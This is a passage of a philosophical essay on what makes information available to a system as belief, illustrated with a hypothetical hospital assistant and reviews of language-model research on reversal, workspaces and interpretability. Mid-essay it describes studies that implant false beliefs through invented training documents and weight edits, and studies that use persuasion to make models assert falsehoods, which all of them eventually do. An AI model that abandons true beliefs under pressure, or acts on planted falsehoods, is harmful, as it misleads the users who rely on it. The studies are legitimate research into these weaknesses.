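The models could conclude that B is A when the prompt stated that A is B, so the limit affected information stored in the weights, not the concepts or the inference. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers an explanation for a simplified model. Under certain assumptions, when the model is trained on facts in one direction, the part of a weight matrix that would have to store them in the other direction stays at zero.

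Newer models do much better, though a gap remains. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of facts when questions were asked in the usual direction and 74 per cent when they were asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. When the researchers offered several answers to choose from, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Jack would probably also do better with a list of names, since he could check which one he associates with 23-H. The results suggest that models often store the connection but have trouble retrieving it in reverse.

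Letting the models reason before they answered also narrowed the gap. This matters for harder questions that require two stored facts. Suppose a model learns from one document who directed a film and from another where that director was born, and we ask for the birthplace of the film's director. If the model can write out its reasoning, it can write down the director's name and use it to recall the birthplace. If it has to answer immediately, it must find the name and use it within a single pass through its layers. A model that succeeded only when it could write out its reasoning could still combine the two facts, as long as we count the text it writes as part of the system. The facts would not be available for this task to the network alone, much as someone may be unable to do a long multiplication without paper.

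### Many separate routines

Breadth of behaviour can also make information seem available to the whole system when it isn't. A system might succeed at a hundred tasks because it has a hundred separate routines, each with its own copy of the relevant information. In the extreme case, it would have a stored reply for every possible input. Such a system would fully satisfy a criterion based only on breadth.

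Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found a similar result in small models. They trained the models to fill in hidden parts of sentences, so the models sometimes had to predict a name from the words that followed it. This raised accuracy on reverse questions about the fictional celebrities from near zero to 86.4 per cent for one type of model and 45.0 per cent for another. When the researchers stopped hiding the names that the reverse questions asked for, accuracy fell to zero.

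Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a single representation of each fact that the models used in both directions, and found little sign of one. The activations for a fact and its reverse were not close together. In one type of model, a probe could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one. They conclude that the models had probably stored each fact twice. The evidence is limited, because the larger of the two language models they used had only four billion weights and the probe could detect only simple, linear relations. But it shows how a model could overcome the reversal curse without storing its facts in a more unified way.

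Changing the information once and seeing what else changes is a better test than counting successes. If a person stops believing that a mushroom is safe, she will leave it out of the soup, throw away the rest and warn her guests. A system with separate copies of the information may correct one and continue to act on the others. The functional reading can require a change to spread throughout the system without assuming anything about what is inside it, because whether the change spreads is a further fact about what the system does.

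### Implanting a fact and following its effects

Slocum and colleagues ran tests of this kind with 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and others were absurd. Besides training the model on invented documents, they tried asserting the claim in the model's instructions and editing particular weights directly.

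The tests of how far a claim spread included practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and questions about the claim's consequences that did not mention it. For example, a model that accepted that cakes bake at 450°F might recommend different safety rules for a bakery. Other questions required rough estimates several steps removed from the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens, which might wear out sooner at higher temperatures. Claims from documents and from instructions both affected many of these answers. Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim and left others alone, as we would expect if it had altered only one of several routines.

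The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all set in a detailed imaginary world in which the claim was true. This variety was a major reason why the claims spread. It may have helped the model form a single, well-connected belief. Alternatively, some documents may have already covered the consequences that the researchers later asked about, so that the model learned many of them separately. The practical tasks somewhat favour the first explanation, because writing code with software tools differs considerably from reading documents.

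Slocum and colleagues also challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and by having another language model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept to the claim, and sometimes used details of the imaginary world to defend it. Models that had the claim only in their instructions often gave it up. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning had almost no effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods, training models on documents that followed from facts in their instructions. These models held on to the claims better than models given only instructions, but still gave them up when someone argued against them over several turns.

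The model used the claims in the instructions in a wide range of tasks, so they were widely available, but they behaved more like suppositions than beliefs. An actor playing a doctor can reason from the premise that she has a patient, but if someone in the audience collapses, she drops the premise and calls for help. A claim can be widely available to a system that merely supposes it, as we should expect if availability is only a necessary condition for belief.

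Internal measurements were less decisive. Ordinary truth probes classified all but the most absurd claims as true, whether they came from documents or instructions, so the probes did not distinguish something like belief from something like supposition. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones from documents, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe might detect implanted claims because the documents sounded surprising, so detection does not prove that the model disbelieves them.

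### One degree of belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder studied many uses of the same information without implanting anything. They gave the models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models produced one probability, two answers on a five-point scale, and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient, for a total of 16 outputs.

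They assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the equation

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, where β > 0

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants α and β could differ from question to question, but the probability of a "yes" answer always had to rise with z. The researchers inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models, and considerably less often for weaker ones.

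Some of the decisions were equivalent but worded differently. Researchers might tell a model to act if the probability is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a correct bet wins two points and an incorrect one loses one. An agent maximizing its average result would treat these alike. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose decisions came closest to following the instructed threshold. This is some evidence that z is more like a belief than like Bratman's acceptance, because the decision changed with the stakes while the estimate behind it stayed the same.

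Agreement among 16 answers does not by itself rule out 16 separate routines, though. If each routine estimated the risk of kidney disease accurately from the patient's record, their answers would agree without depending on a common state. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for several answers after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning. The patient's record cannot explain this, because it was the same throughout. At least in these tests, the answers seem to have depended on a shared source that included the written reasoning.

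However, the 16 questions all concern a single uncertain matter, so the model's answers do not show whether it would use its view of the patient's kidneys to suggest a diet or explain why she is tired. The answers are strong evidence that one estimate can guide many decisions, but weaker evidence that the model can use it in other kinds of projects.

### Pressure to give up a belief

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models protect propositions on which many others depend. They chose five that seemed hard to give up, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, and tried to persuade eight models from October 2025 and eight from February 2026 to abandon them. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats patterns in its training data, and used its earlier concessions against it. They offered no evidence that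 the propositions were false.

Every model eventually gave in. The models from 2025 usually gave in within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship persuaded some of them that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some of the later models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals and gave in only to more elaborate arguments about whether they could know anything. No model continued to affirm the proposition while admitting that it could not answer an argument.

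The study shows that such failures occur, but not how common they are. Each model had five attempts at each proposition, and a single failure was enough to count as failing on that proposition. A model counted as giving way if it asserted the falsehood or merely withheld judgement. The paper describes the procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that conversations stopped when a model gave way and in another that they all continued for 20 turns. The study had no human participants, so we do not know how many people would have maintained every proposition through the same conversation.

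Giving way does not clearly show a lack of availability. Someone who abandons a belief too easily may have been using it freely until then. A model that writes "The Earth is flat" after a long appeal to trust may also just be going along with the user. To test availability, the researchers could have asked the model at that point to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago or to work out the time in Tokyo. If it still relied on a round Earth, the information was available for planning but not for the conversation. If its answers changed too, the concession would have had some of the effects of a change of belief. Sokol and colleagues report that one model then described how ships and stars would look from a flat Earth, but they acknowledge that it might only have been reasoning from a supposition.

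### What a graded criterion would look like

Since people have gaps in their access and machines can succeed by separate routines, no single test will do. A graded criterion could begin with the tasks in which a concept ought to matter, given what the system is trying to do. Let u be the system's success in using the concept in each task, from 0 to 1, and let w be the importance of that task. The range of the concept's use is then

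(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose five equally important tasks on the ward depend on whether a patient has sepsis: ordering tests, answering the nurse, choosing antibiotics, arranging a bed and postponing surgery. The original assistant uses its information about bed 12 only to order tests, so it scores 1/5, or 0.2.

This number is useful but leaves out too much. An assistant with five separate sepsis detectors, one for each task, could score 1 without a single reusable concept. So the criterion should also include how freely the concept combines with others, even in cases the designers didn't prepare for, and how far a correction spreads. Suppose a doctor discovers that the patient in bed 12 has a drug reaction, not sepsis, and enters this once. The assistant with five detectors might cancel the blood tests but still postpone the surgery, while an assistant that reasoned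 from one revisable judgement would change both plans.

If the five detectors always updated together and handled new cases as well as a single judgement would, we would have no reason, on the functional reading, to treat them differently from a single judgement. Someone who still thought the difference mattered would need another reading of "available".

There is also no natural threshold at which information becomes belief. Elga and Rayo's "sufficient portion" is deliberately vague, and the importance of the tasks depends partly on why we are asking. A hospital manager can correctly predict how many blood tests the assistant will order by saying that it thinks the patient has sepsis, but the patient's nurse also needs the assistant to be able to tell her that the patient has sepsis.

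## Availability as a feature of architecture

On the architectural reading of the criterion, a concept is available to a system only if a single representation containing the concept can reach many of the system's processes. An assistant with five sepsis detectors, one for each task, such as ordering tests, answering nurses or scheduling surgery, fails this test because each process depends on a different detector. It fails even if the detectors agree so well that it behaves exactly like an assistant that relies on a single judgement.

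A computer that sends a message to five programs usually makes five copies of it, but the copies count as "one and the same" if they have a common source. If engineers alter the source, all five programs receive the altered message, but if they alter one of five independent detectors, they affect only one program. If the engineers add a mechanism that keeps the five detectors synchronized, that mechanism is a common source, and the assistant has a better claim to pass.

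Anyone who prefers the functional reading can agree that a common source is useful evidence of availability, since it explains why a correction spreads and gives us reason to expect the next one to spread too. The architectural reading also implies that without a common source the concept is not available at all, whatever the system does. The main argument for this is a thought experiment about a machine.

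### A machine that looks up its answers

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Some people have thought that anything that can pass must be intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass without being intelligent.

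The programmers of Block's imagined machine consider every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is finite because people type at a limited speed. The programmers store the conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of those. It continues this way until the hour is over.

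We can set out Block's argument as follows:

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge might type.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.
4. Another system could have the same capacity and be intelligent.
5. So whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

The first premise is true by construction, and few people would deny the fourth. Block supports the second by arguing that the machine only echoes the intelligence of its programmers. If it prints a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Block also allows that the table could arise by chance, and then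 there would be nobody's intelligence to echo. He adds that the machine's processing lacks a certain "richness", though he admits he cannot say exactly what this is.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine is also a problem for the functional reading. Suppose the judge types that the patient in bed 12 has sepsis, asks whether to postpone her surgery, and then mentions that the doctor has changed the diagnosis. The table contains a sensible reply to each message, including the correction. In conversation, at least, the machine would do well on the range of a concept's uses, on new combinations and on the spread of corrections. Yet it has no representation of sepsis that contributes to more than one reply. The word "sepsis" occurs in a vast number of entries, and changing one would not change the others.

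The argument gives less support to any particular architecture. Block claims only that at least one way of producing behaviour rules out intelligence. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. So even if a table is not enough, it doesn't follow that a system needs one representation that reaches many processes. The lack of such a representation could plausibly explain what is wrong with the table, but the example does not prove that it does.

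### Whether the machine is possible, and whether it matters

Block considers the objection that his machine would be far too big. By one estimate, English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's test contains 100 sentences, there are

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumed that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so the longest possible test, in seconds, is roughly

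log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7

If the whole universe stored one bit in every Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom, the limit would be about 37 seconds. It falls to about 27 seconds because the machine must also retrieve its replies before the test ends, and no signal travels faster than light. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would have a limit of less than six seconds. Better technology would hardly help, because each extra second multiplies the storage required by about 100,000.

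Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to pass the test, but it is less effective against someone who treats passing as evidence about real machines. Shieber argues that the test can itself show that a machine meets the extra conditions critics place on intelligence, because, by his figures, a real machine that converses for an hour cannot be reading all its replies from a table.

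However, this does not remove the problem for the functional reading, because small-scale duplication takes few resources. Five sepsis detectors would fit easily into one hospital, and the small models that had probably stored each fact twice actually existed. Block suggests a less demanding hybrid for imitating ordinary, inattentive people. It would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words such as "father".

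Other philosophers doubt that the inner workings of Block's machine matter. Block quotes Michael Dummett's view that if a robot behaved like a speaker, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning as rightly as we could a human being, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine is not intelligent, but thinks the reason is its linguistic behaviour. If he is right, Block has not shown that intelligence depends on internal processing.

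McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the second premise. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and another program "optimises" it by working out in advance what the first would say in every possible conversation. The result is a table of replies that nobody composed. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we were willing to credit to the original program. In his view, people dismiss the table because they attend to the simple procedure that searches it and ignore the table as a whole. Searle's critics similarly complain that he considered the man and ignored the room.

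But optimisation can preserve what a program does while changing how it does it. If engineers replaced a program that multiplies numbers with a list of products, nothing would be multiplying any more. Similarly, the original model might use a single representation of sepsis to produce a hundred different replies, while the table has a hundred separate entries. A representationalist can therefore accept that the original has beliefs about sepsis and deny that the table does. Dispositionalists will probably side with McDermott, but they must then accept that a long enough list could have beliefs. Block's example will not force them to give up their view, but it makes the architectural reading attractive to anyone unwilling to accept that consequence.

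### Modules and central thought

Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) describes an architecture in which some information reaches general reasoning and some does not. Fodor thought that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, specialised systems that use little of what the person believes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we have measured them, because our belief that they are equal does not affect the module.

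The restriction also applies in the other direction. A module passes its output to central thought, where we reason and form beliefs, but central thought has hardly any access to the module's intermediate results. The encyclopedia entry *Modularity of Mind* explains that these results are inaccessible to consciousness, so we cannot report them. This would explain why the viewers of Julesz's random dots could say which dots looked nearer, since depth is an output of the visual system, but knew nothing of binocular disparity, which is an intermediate result.

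On Fodor's view, then, a concept is available if it occurs in central thought. The hospital's sepsis network is more isolated than an ordinary module, because even its output reaches only one rule. But Fodor's view tells us more about what central thought cannot reach than about how central thought works, which he was pessimistic about explaining. It also doesn't explain how information that begins inside a specialised procedure might later become available outside it.

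### Information in the system and information for the system

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that information often makes this transition as children develop, a process she called representational redescription. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) retells one of her examples, about the French phrase "un mouchoir", which can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". A young child uses it correctly for both. Later the child may say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", which is incorrect but separates the two meanings. Later still, the child drops the extra word and sounds the same as before. Karmiloff-Smith held that the representations behind the phrase are now different, and that the child can use them to plan what to say and perhaps become conscious of them.

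The first and last stages resemble Block's pair of systems, since the behaviour is the same and the processing differs. In the child's case, however, the mistake she made in between and the abilities she had gained by the end are evidence of the difference. Karmiloff-Smith also thought that success, rather than failure, leads a child to redescribe what she knows. The child who says "un de mouchoir" was not making an error that needed correcting before she began to say it.

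In "The Cognizer's Innards" (1993), Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark applied this idea to neural networks. A trained network can perform a task well, but everything it has learned about the task is mixed together in the same weights, so it cannot work on one part separately. Dennett's *Learning and Labeling* (1993) quotes them as calling this knowledge "in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system". They concluded that the networks of their day accounted for a child's initial learning but not for the redescription that follows. They thought that even the networks that could retain information about earlier inputs lacked redescription.

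As a remedy, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also proposed keeping the original network for its usual task and trimming a copy, which might then be simple enough for other processes to use. The trimming would use a technique Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky had developed, which removes the least relevant units from a trained network. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, thought this was the most original suggestion in their paper, but warned that it was not yet a working model.

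McClelland, whose own network was among those they discussed, agrees that standard networks did not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He describes later work with Andrew Lampinen in which one pattern of activation sets the weights of a second network that plays a game. Another network learns to turn the pattern for winning a game into a pattern for losing it, and can then do the same for games where it was not trained to make this change. Another process can therefore operate on the knowledge in the weights. But Lampinen arranged this from outside, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children do it for themselves. Current language models can do something closer to redescription when they write down a stored fact and reason from the written version, at least for facts they can put into words.

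Abrahamsen doubts that children need new representations. She imagines a girl called Paloma who can draw a person, but only by running through the whole routine. Later, when someone asks her to draw a man who doesn't exist, she leaves out a leg. Later still, she swaps an arm and a leg. Karmiloff-Smith would say that Paloma has redescribed her drawing routine. Abrahamsen suggests that Paloma had the concepts LEG and ARM all along and has since acquired processes that can select and rearrange them and connect them to the routine.

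This explanation is simpler in one way, because it does not add a second set of representations. Abrahamsen admits the difficulty that such general processes should improve a child's abilities in every area at once, while Karmiloff-Smith claimed that each area develops separately. But Abrahamsen points out that the changes come at similar ages in several areas, with the first redescriptions at about five. If she is right, a concept's availability depends more on whether the right processes can reach it than on its format.

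Dennett proposes that language gives children concepts they can think about. A small child hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and repeats the words without understanding much of them. The words become familiar labels for situations, which the child can later recall, compare and reason with. A polar bear deals with snow skilfully, but on his account it cannot think about snow in general. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought he had this backwards, and that our ability to use language depends on a deeper ability to redescribe what we know.

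The hospital assistant shows that a label is not enough, because nothing connects the language model's word "sepsis" to the detector. A child would be in a similar position if they could say "hot" and pulled away from hot stoves but never connected the two.

### Concepts as an interface

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) gives an account of how concepts make this kind of connection. He thinks that human thought combines general reasoning with many special-purpose systems, such as those that plan routes, simulate movements or estimate how rewarding something will be. A concept connects the two because we can reason with it as a component of thoughts and also use it to access the information that these systems store.

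He asks us to imagine a crab skiing in a graduation gown. Nobody has seen one, but we can picture the snow and the gown flapping as the crab goes downhill, and work out what it does with its claws. The concepts CRAB and SKIING combine in a new way, and each contributes images and assumptions. Reasoning alone would not provide the images, and nothing in a system that specialised in movement would lead it to combine the two concepts.

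Shea distinguishes the concept we use in a thought from the store of information it gives access to. This helps the criterion, because a person can have the concept SPORT available while drawing on only a little of what she knows about sport. She needs a representation that she can use in reasoning and that can retrieve the rest when it is relevant.

For the hospital assistant to have SEPSIS in this sense, the language model would need an element that it could use both to reason and to retrieve the network's number for any patient. The five separate detectors do not provide one.

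Shea's book is about humans, and mainly about conscious deliberation, so it does not show that every believer must have concepts of this kind. A simpler animal or a very different machine might have beliefs without any general reasoning to connect to its special-purpose systems. But his account explains better than Fodor's why it matters that information reaches central thought. When we decide whether to join a group at a party, we consider the route across the room together with how awkward the conversation might be. Shea uses the image of a workspace for the place where we combine such information.

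### How a global workspace works

Global workspace theory makes the comparison more precise. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988 as a theory of consciousness, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a version for the brain. We can explain it with a redesigned hospital assistant:

1. Specialised processes work at the same time. One estimates the risk of sepsis, another keeps track of beds, another manages the operating theatre, and another talks to the staff.
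2. The processes compete to put a message into a shared store.
3. The store has limited capacity. When the risk for bed 12 rises sharply, the message about sepsis gets in, and a message about clean linen has to wait.
4. The store broadcasts its contents to all the processes.
5. Each process uses the message together with its own information. The theatre process postpones the patient's operation, and the language model tells the nurse about the risk.

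The broadcast provides the common source that the five detectors lacked. The broadcast and its use matter most for the criterion, which does not seem to need all five steps. Competition and limited capacity may help explain why people can attend to only a few things at once, but if a machine could broadcast everything it represented, its concepts would be no less available.

The theory also describes what happens to information at a particular moment, but a dispositional belief can last while the workspace contains nothing about it. The architectural reading should therefore require that a representation can enter the workspace when it is relevant, not that it is already there.

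In 2017 Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider distinguished two abilities that people often treat as one when they ask whether a machine could be conscious. Global availability makes a piece of information accessible to many processes for use in reasoning, speech and action. Self-monitoring lets a system represent its own states, for example by estimating how likely it is to be wrong. They illustrated the lack of global availability with a car's low-fuel light. In an ordinary car, the light comes on but the navigation system does not look for a petrol station.

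Global availability and self-monitoring can occur separately. Typists sometimes slow down after a mistake they haven't noticed, so some process has registered the error without making it generally available. Conversely, the redesigned assistant could broadcast that a patient has sepsis without representing how reliable its judgement is, or that it has made a judgement at all. The architectural reading requires only global availability.

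### Testing whether a system uses its workspace

A trained network may have a workspace and make little use of it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents a series of tests for this. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about invented worlds with four people, four objects and four places. In the main models, one module reads only the records of who holds each object, another reads only the records of where each person is, and two more have no records. The modules communicate only through a workspace, and they compete for it over four rounds before the model produces each word.

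To say where the football is, the model has to find out who holds it and then where that person is. A correct answer does not show how the modules divided this work. The module that answers might receive the holder's name and look up that person's location in its own records. Or the message it receives might already contain the location, and the module only has to pass it on. In both cases, the model would fail if we cut the connection.

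He and Wu distinguish these possibilities by swapping a message. In the world that the question is about, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers run the model on the first world but replace the message about who holds what with the one from the second. The answer should then depend on what the receiving module does:

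| What the receiving module does | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Passes on the answer from the second world | Kitchen |
| Combines the new holder's name with its own records | Hospital |

The test correctly classified simple networks that the researchers had built either to pass on answers or to combine information. The four main models combined information. They correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions that required both modules, and they gave the "hospital" kind of answer in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases after the swap, compared with 0.4 per cent without the swap. When the researchers set the broadcast to zero, accuracy on the two-module questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, to roughly what guessing among four options would give, while accuracy on questions that needed only one module fell by at most 2.3 points.

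A further experiment showed that the message worked by changing which record the receiving module looked up, from Jeff's to Bill's. When the researchers left the new message in place but restored the request the module had originally sent to its memory, the original output returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases.

They also trained models in which three modules receive the same message but have different records, about places, colours and access rights. After they swapped a single message, all three modules gave the right combined answer for their own records in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent without the swap. This comes close to what the architectural reading requires, because one representation reaches several processes and each uses it in its own way.

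Two other models, trained by He and Wu, had a workspace but hardly used it, because one module could read all the records and worked out the answers by itself. Both models had four modules, four rounds and a competitive broadcast, and their output had direct access to the workspace. They answered every test question correctly. Setting the broadcast to zero still left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and replacing it throughout with the broadcast from another input changed none of the 2,048 outputs.

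A defender of workspace theory might object that these models never had the right architecture, since the theory requires specialised processes and one module could read everything. That objection is reasonable here, but it does not apply to another pair of models, which had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. Both answered almost every question correctly, and both failed without the workspace. Yet after the swap, one passed on the answer from the second world in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the message with its own records in all 512. We could not have told the two models apart from their architecture.

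Whether a process receives information or only an instruction affects whether a concept is available to it. Suppose the sepsis network sends the theatre process the instruction "postpone", and the theatre process carries it out. The instruction has come through the workspace and had an effect, but the theatre process has not used the concept SEPSIS. It would have come closer to using the concept if it had received "sepsis, bed 12" and compared this with its own information about how urgent the operation was.

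Switching off the workspace can also understate its importance. In two models with a second route between the modules, zeroing the broadcast reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But swapping a message produced 76 and 134 combined answers, compared with 3 and 2 when the researchers added random noise of a similar size. The models therefore used the workspace, even though they could answer almost as well without it.

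Models still combined information when the researchers replaced the workspace's competition with fixed, equal weights, and when modules sent messages directly to one another instead of broadcasting them. This suggests that a global workspace is not the only way to make information available.

These are very small models in very simple worlds. The main ones have 6.9 million weights, and their designers decided which module could read which records. The researchers also tested a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion weights, but only on a task in which it generated a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. On that task, the swap raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. None of the experiments tested whether a module could use a message for a new kind of task, as a person can with a concept she has mastered.

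We can draw negative conclusions from a system's architecture more safely than positive ones until someone tests how the system uses it. If no route leads from the sepsis signal to the language model, we know that the signal cannot affect what the nurse hears. If the engineers add a workspace, we know only that the signal could affect it. To find out whether it does, we would still have to change the message about bed 12 and see whether the assistant's answers and plans change in the right ways. The same applies to the workspace-like representations that researchers have reported in large language models, which nobody designed into them.

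## Evidence for a shared workspace in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic argue that a workspace formed during training in Claude, the company's family of language models, although nobody designed it. They report that a small part of the models' activity carries concepts that the models can name, reason with and use in many different tasks. The rest, which is most of the activity, seems to do routine work such as keeping sentences grammatical.

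People can usually put into words whatever has entered their workspace, so Gurnee and colleagues first looked for activity that would make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if it was not about to say it. They then tested whether this activity also had the other properties expected from global workspace theory. Because the activity was selected for its effects on speech and could easily have played no part in reasoning, any role in reasoning is stronger evidence of a workspace than its effects on speech.

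### The Jacobian lens

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, h, that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a fixed matrix, W, to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Earlier versions of the list are harder to interpret because the middle layers may encode information differently.

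Gurnee and colleagues translate the earlier lists with a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. It records how much each number in the final list would change, at the same token or a later one, if we slightly changed each number in h. They computed these tables for 1,000 sample texts and averaged them, separately for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

To read a list h from that layer, they replace all the remaining layers with J and then apply the model's usual last steps:

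scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before W. The scores rank the whole vocabulary. Each row of W · J is the "lens vector" for one token, which gives the direction in which a small change to h most increases that token's average score.

In an invented miniature, h has only two numbers, and we average over two texts, one about webs and one about pets:

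| Change to h | Effect on "spider" in the text about webs | Effect on "spider" in the text about pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the first number by 1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Raise the second number by 1 | +4 | −4 | 0 |

The lens vector for "spider" is (2, 0). Suppose the one for "ant" is (−1, 1). If we ignore the rescaling, the list h = (3, 5) gives

spider: 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 6
ant: −1 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 2

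and the lens ranks "spider" above "ant". The second number strongly affects "spider" in both texts, but in opposite directions, so it drops out of the average. Gurnee and colleagues average for exactly this reason. They want the activity that generally disposes a model to say "spider", rather than activity that happens to lead to the word in one text.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of activations one can build by adding, but not subtracting, a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The limit on the number of vectors is essential because the vocabulary has more tokens than h has numbers, and with enough vectors one could build almost any activation.

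If we number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth, the J-space behaves like a workspace from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers the lens mostly returns noise, and in later layers it just predicts the next token. Within the workspace range, the same word often stays at the top of the ranking from one token to the next, as we would expect if the model were keeping track of a topic. Even in these layers, the J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

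Around 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, though many concern the same thing. For example, when the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also ranked "whale", "fish" and "ocean" highly. With lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared anywhere in the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals dropped out almost immediately.

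### Reporting a concept and keeping it active

Gurnee and colleagues tested five properties, the first of which is that a model can report what is in the J-space. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, the model named rugby.

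This result is unsurprising given how the researchers found the vectors, but a further test is more informative. They recorded the model's pattern of activity for a concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. They then scaled both parts to the same size and swapped each in turn for the corresponding part of a new concept. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Swapping the remainder had no effect when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

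The second property is control. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens ranked "orange" first in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting. Without an instruction, these concepts almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

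A question can have the same effect as an instruction. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three points as it read the same passage. In the first case, the model used a grammatical fact without having the label active, like the speaker who judges sentences by rules she cannot state.

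### Reasoning with unspoken steps

The third property concerns reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, although neither the prompt nor the answer names it. The lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

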